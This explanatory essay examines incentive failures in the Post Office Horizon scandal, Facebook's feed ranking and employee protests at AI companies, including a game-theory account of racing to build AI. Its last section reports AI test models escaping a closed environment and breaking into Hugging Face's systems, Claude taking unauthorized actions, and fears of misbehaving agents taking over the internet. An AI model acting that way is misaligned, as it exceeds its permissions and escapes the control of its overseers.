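In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court (2019) that bugs in both the original version of Horizon and Horizon Online could have caused the shortfalls, and had caused such shortfalls many times. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. He called the original version "not remotely robust". He found Horizon Online somewhat better, but still thought its reliability questionable until a later version arrived in 2017. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the manager's knowledge.

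Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, drew the practical lesson from the judgment that a party should advance a realistic case. Patrick Green had led the claimants' legal team, so he was hardly neutral, but Fraser was worried enough about the evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases to refer it to the Director of Public Prosecutions. Fraser had not ruled on any individual conviction. Appeals against the convictions came later, and some former managers were too frightened or exhausted to bring one.

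Courts had quashed 111 convictions by July 2025, according to *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* (Williams, 2025). Parliament quashed most of the others in May 2024 through an Act covering whole categories of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own Act. By early 2026 the Ministry of Justice had identified 611 convictions quashed under Parliament's Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered the ministry's letters, which a lawyer for the claimants attributed to trauma and mistrust.

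The Act was constitutionally awkward, because Parliament overturned the verdicts of courts without looking at each case. It will also have cleared some people who had stolen. Ministers accepted that risk, but required anyone claiming compensation under the Act to sign a statement of innocence. The Post Office's evidence was so unreliable that the courts would have struggled to identify the guilty anyway. Case-by-case review would also have taken time, and many of the innocent were old.

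### Harm and redress

The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, describes bankruptcies, broken marriages and abuse from neighbours. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had considered suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it. Families attributed thirteen deaths to Horizon, including those of six former postmasters. Williams called the link a "real possibility" but could not make a definite finding. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* explains that the inquiry's hearings examined only one death in detail, that of Griffiths, out of concern for the families. Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *In Your Own Words* (2025) has since collected people's own descriptions of the damage to their health.

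About 236 people went to prison. Kamran Ashraf, who ran a branch in north London, pleaded guilty over a £25,000 shortfall, partly to spare his pregnant wife further investigation. He received a nine-month prison sentence. A court cleared him in 2020. His wife told the inquiry that they both still had post-traumatic stress disorder and that their relationship was broken.

By 31 January 2026, claimants had received about £1.44 billion across three schemes. People whose convictions were quashed can take a fixed sum of £600,000 and most others can take £75,000, or either group can ask for an individual assessment. The Justice Gap reports that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Assessed claims took 450 days on average, and fixed-sum claims took 143 days instead of the intended 30. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing by the time of that report.

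Prosecutors have not yet decided whether to charge anyone from the Post Office or Fujitsu. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution and hoped to finish their files by late 2027 or early 2028 if they could recruit enough investigators. Any trial will come well over a decade after most of the convictions. The possible offences include perjury, perverting the course of justice and, according to The Independent's *Police consider corporate manslaughter charges in Post Office scandal*, corporate manslaughter. The Solicitors Regulation Authority also has more than 20 open investigations into lawyers and law firms.

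### Were the managers a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how human operators are blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

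The Dalmellington fault fits this pattern well. The manager pressed Enter four times, so someone could easily have called the fault user error, although a better-designed screen would have made the extra presses harmless. Subpostmasters were also the people closest to the software, and they had no way to inspect or repair it.

Unlike the pilots of Flight 447, who did make mistakes, many subpostmasters had made none, and no money was missing. A crash obviously needs explaining, but each conviction for theft made it look as though Horizon had worked, so blaming the subpostmasters hid the software's failure as well as shifting responsibility for it onto them.

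"Moral crumple zone" describes the managers' position well, but it makes what happened to them sound more accidental than it was. The pattern Elish describes can develop without anyone intending it, whereas the Post Office's contract charged managers for shortfalls before anyone knew the cause, and the Post Office employed investigators and lawyers to enforce its claims. Nigel Railton, its current chair, acknowledged in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades".

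### Why leaving did not protect them

Of the cases so far, this one shows most directly a system working against the material interests of people who operated it. Judge Cassell objected to the sentence he imposed, but his salary was safe whatever he did. Robodebt's officers could protect their careers by keeping quiet. A subpostmaster with a false shortfall wanted the Post Office to stop demanding the money, and she would have been richer and safer if it had, so her considered wishes matched her welfare.

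Her position was also worse than an employee's because leaving cost her more. Suppose a manager has put £60,000 into a branch and Horizon shows a false shortfall of £500 a month. Staying costs her £6,000 a year. If she leaves and cannot sell the branch, she loses the £60,000, equal to ten years of shortfalls, and the Post Office can still pursue her for the old ones. A participation constraint protects people only if they can leave without losing what they have put in.

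Some of the people who operated the system could benefit from the prosecutions, since investigators could earn bonuses and executives could report a sounder business. It is also unclear what most subpostmasters thought at the time. A subpostmaster whose accounts always balanced might have been glad to see the Post Office prosecute people she took for thieves, and even Misra first suspected her own staff. Many subpostmasters may have agreed with the prosecutions, but only because few knew how many others had trouble balancing their accounts.

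The Post Office belonged to the state, and taxpayers would have been far better off if someone had believed its managers in 2000. The Post Office did collect money it was not owed, and Second Sight suspected that some of this ended up in its profits, but the state has since set aside about £2 billion for redress.

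## Facebook employees and the ranking of posts

The subpostmasters could neither inspect Horizon nor correct it, and its errors cost many of them their savings. Facebook's engineers wrote the software they operated, could run experiments to see what it did, and were highly paid. Some of them still came to think the software was harming people, but they could change it only when their managers agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so neither the staff nor the other owners can overrule him. He renamed the company Meta in 2021, but it still runs Facebook and Instagram.

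### How a post gets its score

When someone opens Facebook, it usually has more than a thousand posts it could show her. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains how the company's software ranks them. A simple model first narrows them to about 500. More powerful models then estimate how likely she is to like, comment on or share each post, and the software combines these estimates into one score. It puts posts with higher scores nearer the top, then makes some final adjustments, such as breaking up a run of videos.

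To combine the estimates, somebody has to decide how much a comment counts compared with a like. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the main values from the start of 2018:

- a like: 1 point
- an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text: 5 points
- a comment, message or reshare of some substance: 30 points

The real formula has many more terms, but a simple version multiplies each predicted chance by its points and adds the results. Here are two invented posts, one of which will go at the top of a user's feed.

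| | Friend's photo of her dog | Friend's reshare of an attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of a substantial comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if every action earns 1 point | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Score with the 2018 points | 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.50 |

The user would still respond to the dog post about twice as often as to the attack. The attack ranks first under the 2018 point system because it draws the kinds of response that are worth the most points.

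Facebook also reduced the points when the people interacting were not close, multiplying them by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A friend had shared the attack, so this reduction presumably would not apply. If a stranger had posted it, it would have scored 0.45 and ranked below the dog post.

### The change of January 2018

Zuckerberg announced that month that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, said the aim was more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). He also warned publishers that fewer people would see their posts (Nieman Lab 2018). Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other, and that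 he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

The company had another reason, which it publicized less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and some staff feared that users would eventually stop coming. An employee in a training video cited both the company's "ethical duty" and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them, and both reasons could well be sincere.

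The change slowed the fall in comments, and more people used Facebook each day. Its effect on time spent there is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz quotes an internal note that lists time looking at the feed among the measures that rose during 2018. These may measure different things. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful and trustworthy, but many of those surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse.

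People outside Facebook soon complained about divisive content. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote that a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care struggled. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. By April 2019 one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

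Publishers and parties had an interest in blaming Facebook, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Facebook's own data are harder to dismiss. Its scientists found that misinformation and violent content were far more common in reshared posts than in posts generally. In 2019 they confirmed that the same was true of misinformation and "toxicity" in posts that drew angry reactions.

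### How the target replaced the purpose

Facebook could count comments but not observe whether an exchange between two people was meaningful, so it needed a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes along with what one wants. According to Metz, staff worked out the points in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries and ran experiments to see which kinds of feedback led people to write more posts of their own.

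The second method already departed somewhat from the purpose. A response that makes someone post again is useful to Facebook, but that person may not have valued it. In the surveys, people cared more about whom they interacted with than how. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare still counted five times as much as a like.

The proxy became less reliable once the software used it to rank posts. A long comment under a friend's holiday photo is usually a good sign, but when software selects from a thousand posts those most likely to draw long comments, it also selects posts that start quarrels. Publishers and politicians then learn what does well and make more of it. Economists call the general pattern *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control.

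The November 2018 memo said that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". Politics could become angrier without anyone wanting it to. A product manager could meet her goal of increasing meaningful interactions, as Facebook counted them, while users argued more.

Facebook could move away from the proxy quickly when it threatened the number of users. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and more video. Warnings about anger took much longer to have any effect, partly because a fall in use shows up on a chart within days, while people can argue for years about whether a post is toxic.

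### Which fixes survived

Data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to reduce harmful content, proposed a series of changes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) and *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) report what happened to several of these proposals.

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Adopted for civic and health posts in spring 2020, but not more widely |
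| Count "angry" for less than other reactions | Refused in 2019, then cut to zero in September 2020 |
| Demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | Adopted in a weaker form in 2020 |
| Tell people afterwards that they had interacted with false news | Refused, except for Covid-19 |
| Demote posts that provoke floods of hateful comments | Adopted for groups but not for pages |
| Give more prominence to higher-quality news publishers | Adopted for a time after the 2020 election |

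Zuckerberg himself limited the first change. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed him in April 2020. She told colleagues that he was open to testing the change on other subjects but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

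Facebook took even longer to settle how much the angry reaction should count. Since 2017 every emoji reaction had counted for five likes. Facebook cut that to four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, then removed "angry" from the score that September. Users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added only about 2 billion points. They had influence because they were concentrated on the worst posts. After Facebook stopped counting them, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

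So managers had more than once turned down a fix that apparently cost the company nothing, and profit doesn't explain that well. A member of staff attributed one refusal to caution about treating some emotions as worth less than others, and employees disagreed among themselves. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

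Cutting the weight was also only a partial remedy. In the two-post example, if all the reactions to the attack post were angry, removing them would reduce its score from 1.50 to 1.00, but its comments would still keep it ahead of the dog post's 0.90. Other protections failed because scores had no upper limit. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

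The reasons for two other refusals are in dispute. People who knew about the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had blocked the false-news notices and restricted the demotion of "hate bait" because both would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied this. He said the notices had worked less well than hoped, and that opponents could get a page demoted by filling it with hateful comments. The risk of such abuse is a serious objection, whatever the policy team's motives were.

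### Posts that were "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people. A Facebook team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and ran two experiments.

In the first experiment, the software moved posts predicted to be bad lower in the feed. Users saw fewer of them but opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a *session*, and executives watch the number closely. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," according to an internal summary. In the second experiment, the software demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first experiment, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook adopted the second version.

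This is unusually direct evidence that visits limited what the staff could do. The team had a model that met its own standard, and it said it changed course because visits fell. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, replied that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to reporters had no power to decide. His first point is compatible with the summary, since an effect on visits can rule out one version without being the only consideration. It seems Facebook has not made public how far visits fell or how much bad content the weaker version left in place, so it is hard to say how much the company gave up to protect its traffic.

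There is a case for caring about sessions, since someone who opens Facebook less often may be missing her cousin's news as well as the quarrels. But she may also be glad to spend the time elsewhere, and the number of sessions does not show which is true.

### What the staff survey measured

Twice a year the company asks its employees about 30 questions in a survey called Pulse. One is about whether Facebook makes the world better. Its exact wording does not seem to be public, and some reporters paraphrase it as whether Facebook has a positive impact on the world.

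| Survey | Share answering yes | People who took the survey |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 72% | not reported |
| October 2018 | 53% | nearly 29,000 |
| May 2020 | 74% | not reported |
| October 2020 | 51% | more than 49,000 |
| Late 2021 | 50% | more than 57,000 |

The 2018 figure, down 19 percentage points in a year, comes from Seetharaman (2018) in The Wall Street Journal, and the 2017 figure comes from Business Insider. Social Media Today, quoting BuzzFeed News, reports the 51 per cent and a fall of 23 points since May, which puts the May figure at 74 per cent. The last row is from The Information's *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*, and no later figure seems to have leaked.

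Facebook had 33,606 employees at the end of September 2018, so about 86 per cent of them took the survey. Depending on what those who didn't take it thought, between 46 and 59 per cent of all staff believed Facebook was making the world better.

Some of the other half may have given neutral answers rather than saying that Facebook was making the world worse. The question also did not mention ranking, and a privacy scandal, executive departures or a falling share price could have made employees' answers more negative in October 2018. Approval then rose to 74 per cent and fell back to 51 within two years. The points for comments and reactions changed much less, and in 2020 they moved in the direction the critics wanted while approval dropped. The survey is therefore a weak measure of agreement with the ranking, but it does show that doubts about the company's overall effect went well beyond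 a few dissidents.

Most doubters seem to have been willing to stay. In 2018 employees intended to remain for another 3.9 years on average, down from 4.3 a year earlier, and about 12 per cent planned to leave within a year. About 81 per cent thought it important to fulfil Facebook's mission of bringing the world closer together, roughly the same share as before.

### Goals, bonuses and shares

Many employees would also have lost money from the changes that some of them wanted, because shares made up a large part of their pay. When a batch came due in November 2018, it was worth 34 per cent less than at the July peak, according to Fortune (2018), and some employees were frustrated that reviewing more content and collecting less data would slow growth and push the price down further. Those employees had a financial interest in fewer fixes, whatever they thought of the posts.

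Team goals probably have more influence on any one decision. Inverse's *Facebook employees aren't impressed with its election preparation* notes that the company often judges employees on growth, such as how much use a new feature gets. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, says the company's focus on individual impact leads some people to chase short-term, measurable wins.

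Suppose an engineer holds $300,000 in shares and expects a $30,000 bonus if her team increases sessions. She is considering a fix that would reduce sessions by 0.5 per cent. Even if the share price fell by the same percentage, she would lose only $1,500 on her shares. If missing the goal halved her bonus, she would lose $15,000. Her shares give her a general reason to want Facebook to grow, but her reason to drop this fix comes mainly from her team's goal. An integrity engineer with a goal of reducing misinformation would have the opposite incentive, so a company can also use goals to make people care about harm. When two teams' goals conflict, senior managers decide which one prevails.

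Pay can also affect what people believe. Gregor Hochmuth, a former Instagram engineer, told Roose and colleagues that when you take home a giant paycheck, you have "to tell yourself that it's for a good cause". He left in 2014, well before these disputes, and the leaked material doesn't prove that anybody dropped a fix to protect a bonus. International Business Times' *The Vibes Are Off* puts median pay at Meta at $417,400 in 2024 and $388,200 in 2025, after cuts to share awards. The participation constraint implies that a company that pays this well can keep many people who dislike what it does.

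### Meta's replies

In October 2021, after Haugen had testified to Congress, Zuckerberg wrote to his staff that the 2018 change was evidence against her, because the company had made it "knowing it would mean people spent less time on Facebook" (Zuckerberg, in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). In early 2018, he had said that recent changes had cut time on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day, as Nieman Lab reported. In 2021, he also called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear next to it (CBS News' *Zuckerberg Says Idea That Facebook Prioritizes Profit Above Safety* (2021)).

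He was right that the company had given up some viewing time. It did so in the hope of getting more comments and keeping its users for longer, and he had said openly in 2018 that he expected this to be good for the business in the end. Two years later he told Stepanov something narrower, that he would not accept a material loss in the interactions themselves.

Another leaked study helps his case. In February 2018, a researcher turned off almost all ranking of posts for some users. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that their experience got worse while Facebook made more money from them. If short-term revenue had been its only aim, the company could have stopped ranking posts.

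It is also uncertain how far ranking changes what people think. In 2020, researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that uncivil posts on Facebook fell by 43 per cent, from about 3.2 to about 1.8 per cent of what people saw. Political polarization did not change significantly in three months. That is good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual users. It is less relevant to the complaint from Poland, because everyone else kept the ranked feed and parties had as much reason as before to write angry posts.

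In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), then the company's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and employees. According to Gizmodo, he also complained of cherry-picked quotations. Haugen chose what to copy and journalists chose what to print, but Meta could have published the full studies, with the size of each effect, and it mostly has not.

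### Instagram and young users

School districts suing Meta and other companies over harm to children quoted more employee messages in a brief that became public in November 2025. One researcher had called Instagram a drug and its staff pushers. In a 2020 study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project, and an employee worried that keeping quiet about the findings would be like tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta answered that the study's method was flawed and that the plaintiffs had chosen misleading quotations.

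In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood. Lawyers in such cases search millions of messages for the most damaging ones. A researcher who compares her employer to a drug dealer may mean it seriously or may be joking bitterly after a bad meeting, and a jury does not have to decide how many of her colleagues agreed.

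### Who the dissenters were

Most of the published criticism of the ranking came from people whose job was to find harm. They knew the evidence better than colleagues who sold advertising or maintained servers, but they also spent their days looking at the worst posts. Roose and colleagues describe a company divided between idealists, including some executives, and pragmatists who feared slower growth or a political backlash. The internal group for employees who wanted to protest had more than 1,500 members in 2020, only a small fraction of the staff.

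Employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because some were content, others had decided they could do more good from inside, and in September 2020 the company discouraged contentious political debate on its open internal forums. Unhappiness is just as hard to interpret. Meta's chief technology officer admitted in June 2026 that morale was near its lowest in 20 years, but the complaints then were mainly about layoffs and software that recorded employees' keystrokes.

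Meta could ask its staff about individual decisions, just as the "bad for the world" team asked users about individual posts. It could describe the two versions of that experiment, including the loss of visits, and ask which one employees would have launched. I suspect most would have chosen the stronger version if the loss was small, but support would have fallen quickly as the cost to their shares increased.

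## Employee protest at AI companies

Facebook's staff surveys recorded doubts but contained no requests that managers change anything. Employees of AI companies have gone further by signing open letters with specific demands. Google employees in 2018 and OpenAI employees in 2023 wrote to their own employers. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of several competing companies wrote to the U.S. government instead.

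| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Cancel a military contract and never build warfare technology | Bring back the chief executive and replace the board | Government support for tools to control the pace of AI development |
| Signers | More than 4,000 | 747 | 1,134 at launch |
| Share of staff | About 6% | 97% | Unknown, but small |
| Leverage | Publicity and about a dozen resignations | A joint threat to leave for Microsoft | The signers' seniority and expertise |
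| Result | Google dropped the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew the promise in 2025 | The chief executive returned within five days | Two companies endorsed the aim, but no binding limit followed by early December |

### Google and the Pentagon

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the programme could also improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that dozens of senior engineers were among the first 3,100 Google employees to sign a protest letter. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the signers wrote (The Washington Times, 2018). The number of signers later passed 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned (Digital Trends, *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven*).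 Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 70,000 employees (Pulse, *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*), so about 94 per cent had not signed.

Google still gave way and chose not to renew the contract. It also published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. But it kept the power to change those principles, and in February 2025 it removed the promise. In 2026 it agreed to let the U.S. military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, a number that later grew to about a thousand. Managers replied that Google "proudly" works with the military.

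Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said staff now have less influence partly because layoffs have made people more cautious. She added that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which makes it harder to organize. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, said some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter.

Refusing the Pentagon also put more business at risk in 2026 than in 2018, when Google gave up one contract. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cut ties with it in February, as Quartz (2026) reports. The Pentagon also told defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google could therefore have lost other customers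 too, and this larger potential loss may explain its firmness just as well as the weakness of its staff does.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023, after senior colleagues raised concerns about his honesty and his approach to safety. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had threatened to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive on Wednesday.

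The staff had help. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that investors were also trying to get Altman back, and that Microsoft, the largest of them, would not oppose his return. But if the staff who threatened to leave had gone, the board could hardly have run the company with the 23 people remaining.

The 97 per cent figure probably overstates how strongly employees supported Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called that deal "as good as dead" without him. So some signers may have been protecting the sale. Wccftech, relaying interviews by Business Insider, reports that some employees felt pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. Anyone who refused to sign would also have been easy to identify if Altman returned,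 because so few refused.

### Why scarce skills give staff leverage

Few people know how to train a leading AI model, and competitors will pay a great deal to hire them. During the OpenAI crisis, Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune, 2023).

An offer like that changes the participation constraint. The ten officials described earlier would put up with an objection that lowered the value of their jobs to them by up to 30, because their best alternative was so much worse. If a researcher's job is worth 100 to her and a competitor's offer is worth 98, she will leave over an objection that lowers her job's value by 3. Her employer also loses more than it would if an ordinary employee left, because it cannot easily replace her and may have to compete against her.

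Employees' threat to quit works best when employers differ. OpenAI's staff could follow Altman to Microsoft and get what they wanted. A Google researcher who objected to the Pentagon's terms in 2026 had fewer places to go, because most of the obvious employers had accepted similar terms. A researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast would only help a competitor move faster by joining it. Companies will also depend less on these employees if AI can do more of their work.

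### A letter to the government

In the July 2026 letter, the signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. They asked the U.S. government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", where "frontier" means the most capable systems.

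The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signers on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number passed 1,200 within about a day. Nobody seems to have published a count by company, but OpenAI alone has about 4,500 employees. Even if all the first-day signers had worked there, about three-quarters of its staff would not have signed. The share who signed could be much higher among researchers working directly on the most capable models.

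The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not say that anyone should do so yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much they disagreed beyond that. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, strongly supported the letter and credited its careful wording with attracting so many signatures. That wording also makes the number of signatures hard to interpret, since the signers include people who want a slowdown soon and people who may never want one.

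### The competitive trap

The signers wrote to a government because they thought no company could slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down. A company that continues at full speed gains 5 in revenue and market position, but it also creates a danger that lowers both companies' results by 3, because a serious accident with one company's AI could hurt both. If only A continues, A gets 5 − 3 = 2 and B gets −3. If both continue, each gets 5 − 3 − 3 = −1. The numbers are invented. A's result comes first in each cell.

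| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B slows down, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and −3 by slowing down. Continuing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get −1, although each would get 0 if both slowed down. Even if every employee of both companies wanted them to slow down, managers who followed these incentives would continue.

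Anthropic has acted on this kind of reasoning. It once promised to stop training its models if their capabilities got too far ahead of its safety measures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead. In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company said a credible slowdown would need leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others.

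### How a rule or inspections would change the choice

Now suppose a law fines any company that continues. With a fine of 3, the table becomes:

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| A continues | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Slowing down is now better for A whether B slows down (0 against −1) or continues (−3 against −4). Any fine above 2 would have this effect, because A gained 2 by continuing in either case. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4.

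Inspections can help even without a fine if the companies face the same choice every month. Suppose each promises to go slowly as long as the other does. A company that secretly keeps going fast gains 2 points a month until its rival finds out and speeds up too, after which both lose 1 point a month. If inspectors discover the cheating after one month, two more months wipe out the gain. If they take six months, the company has gained 12 points, which take a year to wipe out. Inspections do little if they are slow, or if a company believes a lead of a few months would decide the race for good.

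### When the trap does not hold

A company will slow down on its own if the danger to itself is large enough. If continuing did each company 6 units of harm instead of 3, the harm would exceed the gain of 5, whatever its rival did. This may be why companies sometimes pause after accidents with their own models.

The gain from racing may also be smaller than it looks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the example, if recruits and customers rewarded a cautious company with benefits worth 3, a company that continued would gain only 5 − 3 = 2 and lose 3. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, and he grants that competition also pushes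 companies to take more risks. But scarce staff could plausibly influence several employers at once this way.

Sometimes companies would behave well if they trusted one another to do the same. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about the Pentagon's demands, saying that officials were trying "to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their argument that this tactic works only if nobody knows where the others stand. If each company would refuse as long as the other did, a public promise might be enough, without a fine. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the July letter partly because it let people know that others also saw a possible need to coordinate. But in the first table such knowledge would not be enough,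 because A gains 2 by continuing even if it is certain that B will slow down.

The companies might also disagree about the danger. If B thinks the danger from each company lowers its payoff by only 1, it expects 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 when both race and 0 when both slow down, so it prefers the race. B would then have no reason to join an agreement to slow down, and a government could slow it down only by force of law.

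### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter's aim at once. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Altman soon said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

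These incidents explain the summer's pauses better than the letter does. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents of its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding them for success) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns. Anthropic had started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

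On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving AI agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet. He borrowed the letter's title and linked to the letter, but did not list it among his reasons.

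Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and said Anthropic would accept them whatever its competitors did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, though he noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help. Agreement with authoritarian countries would come last, if it was possible at all.

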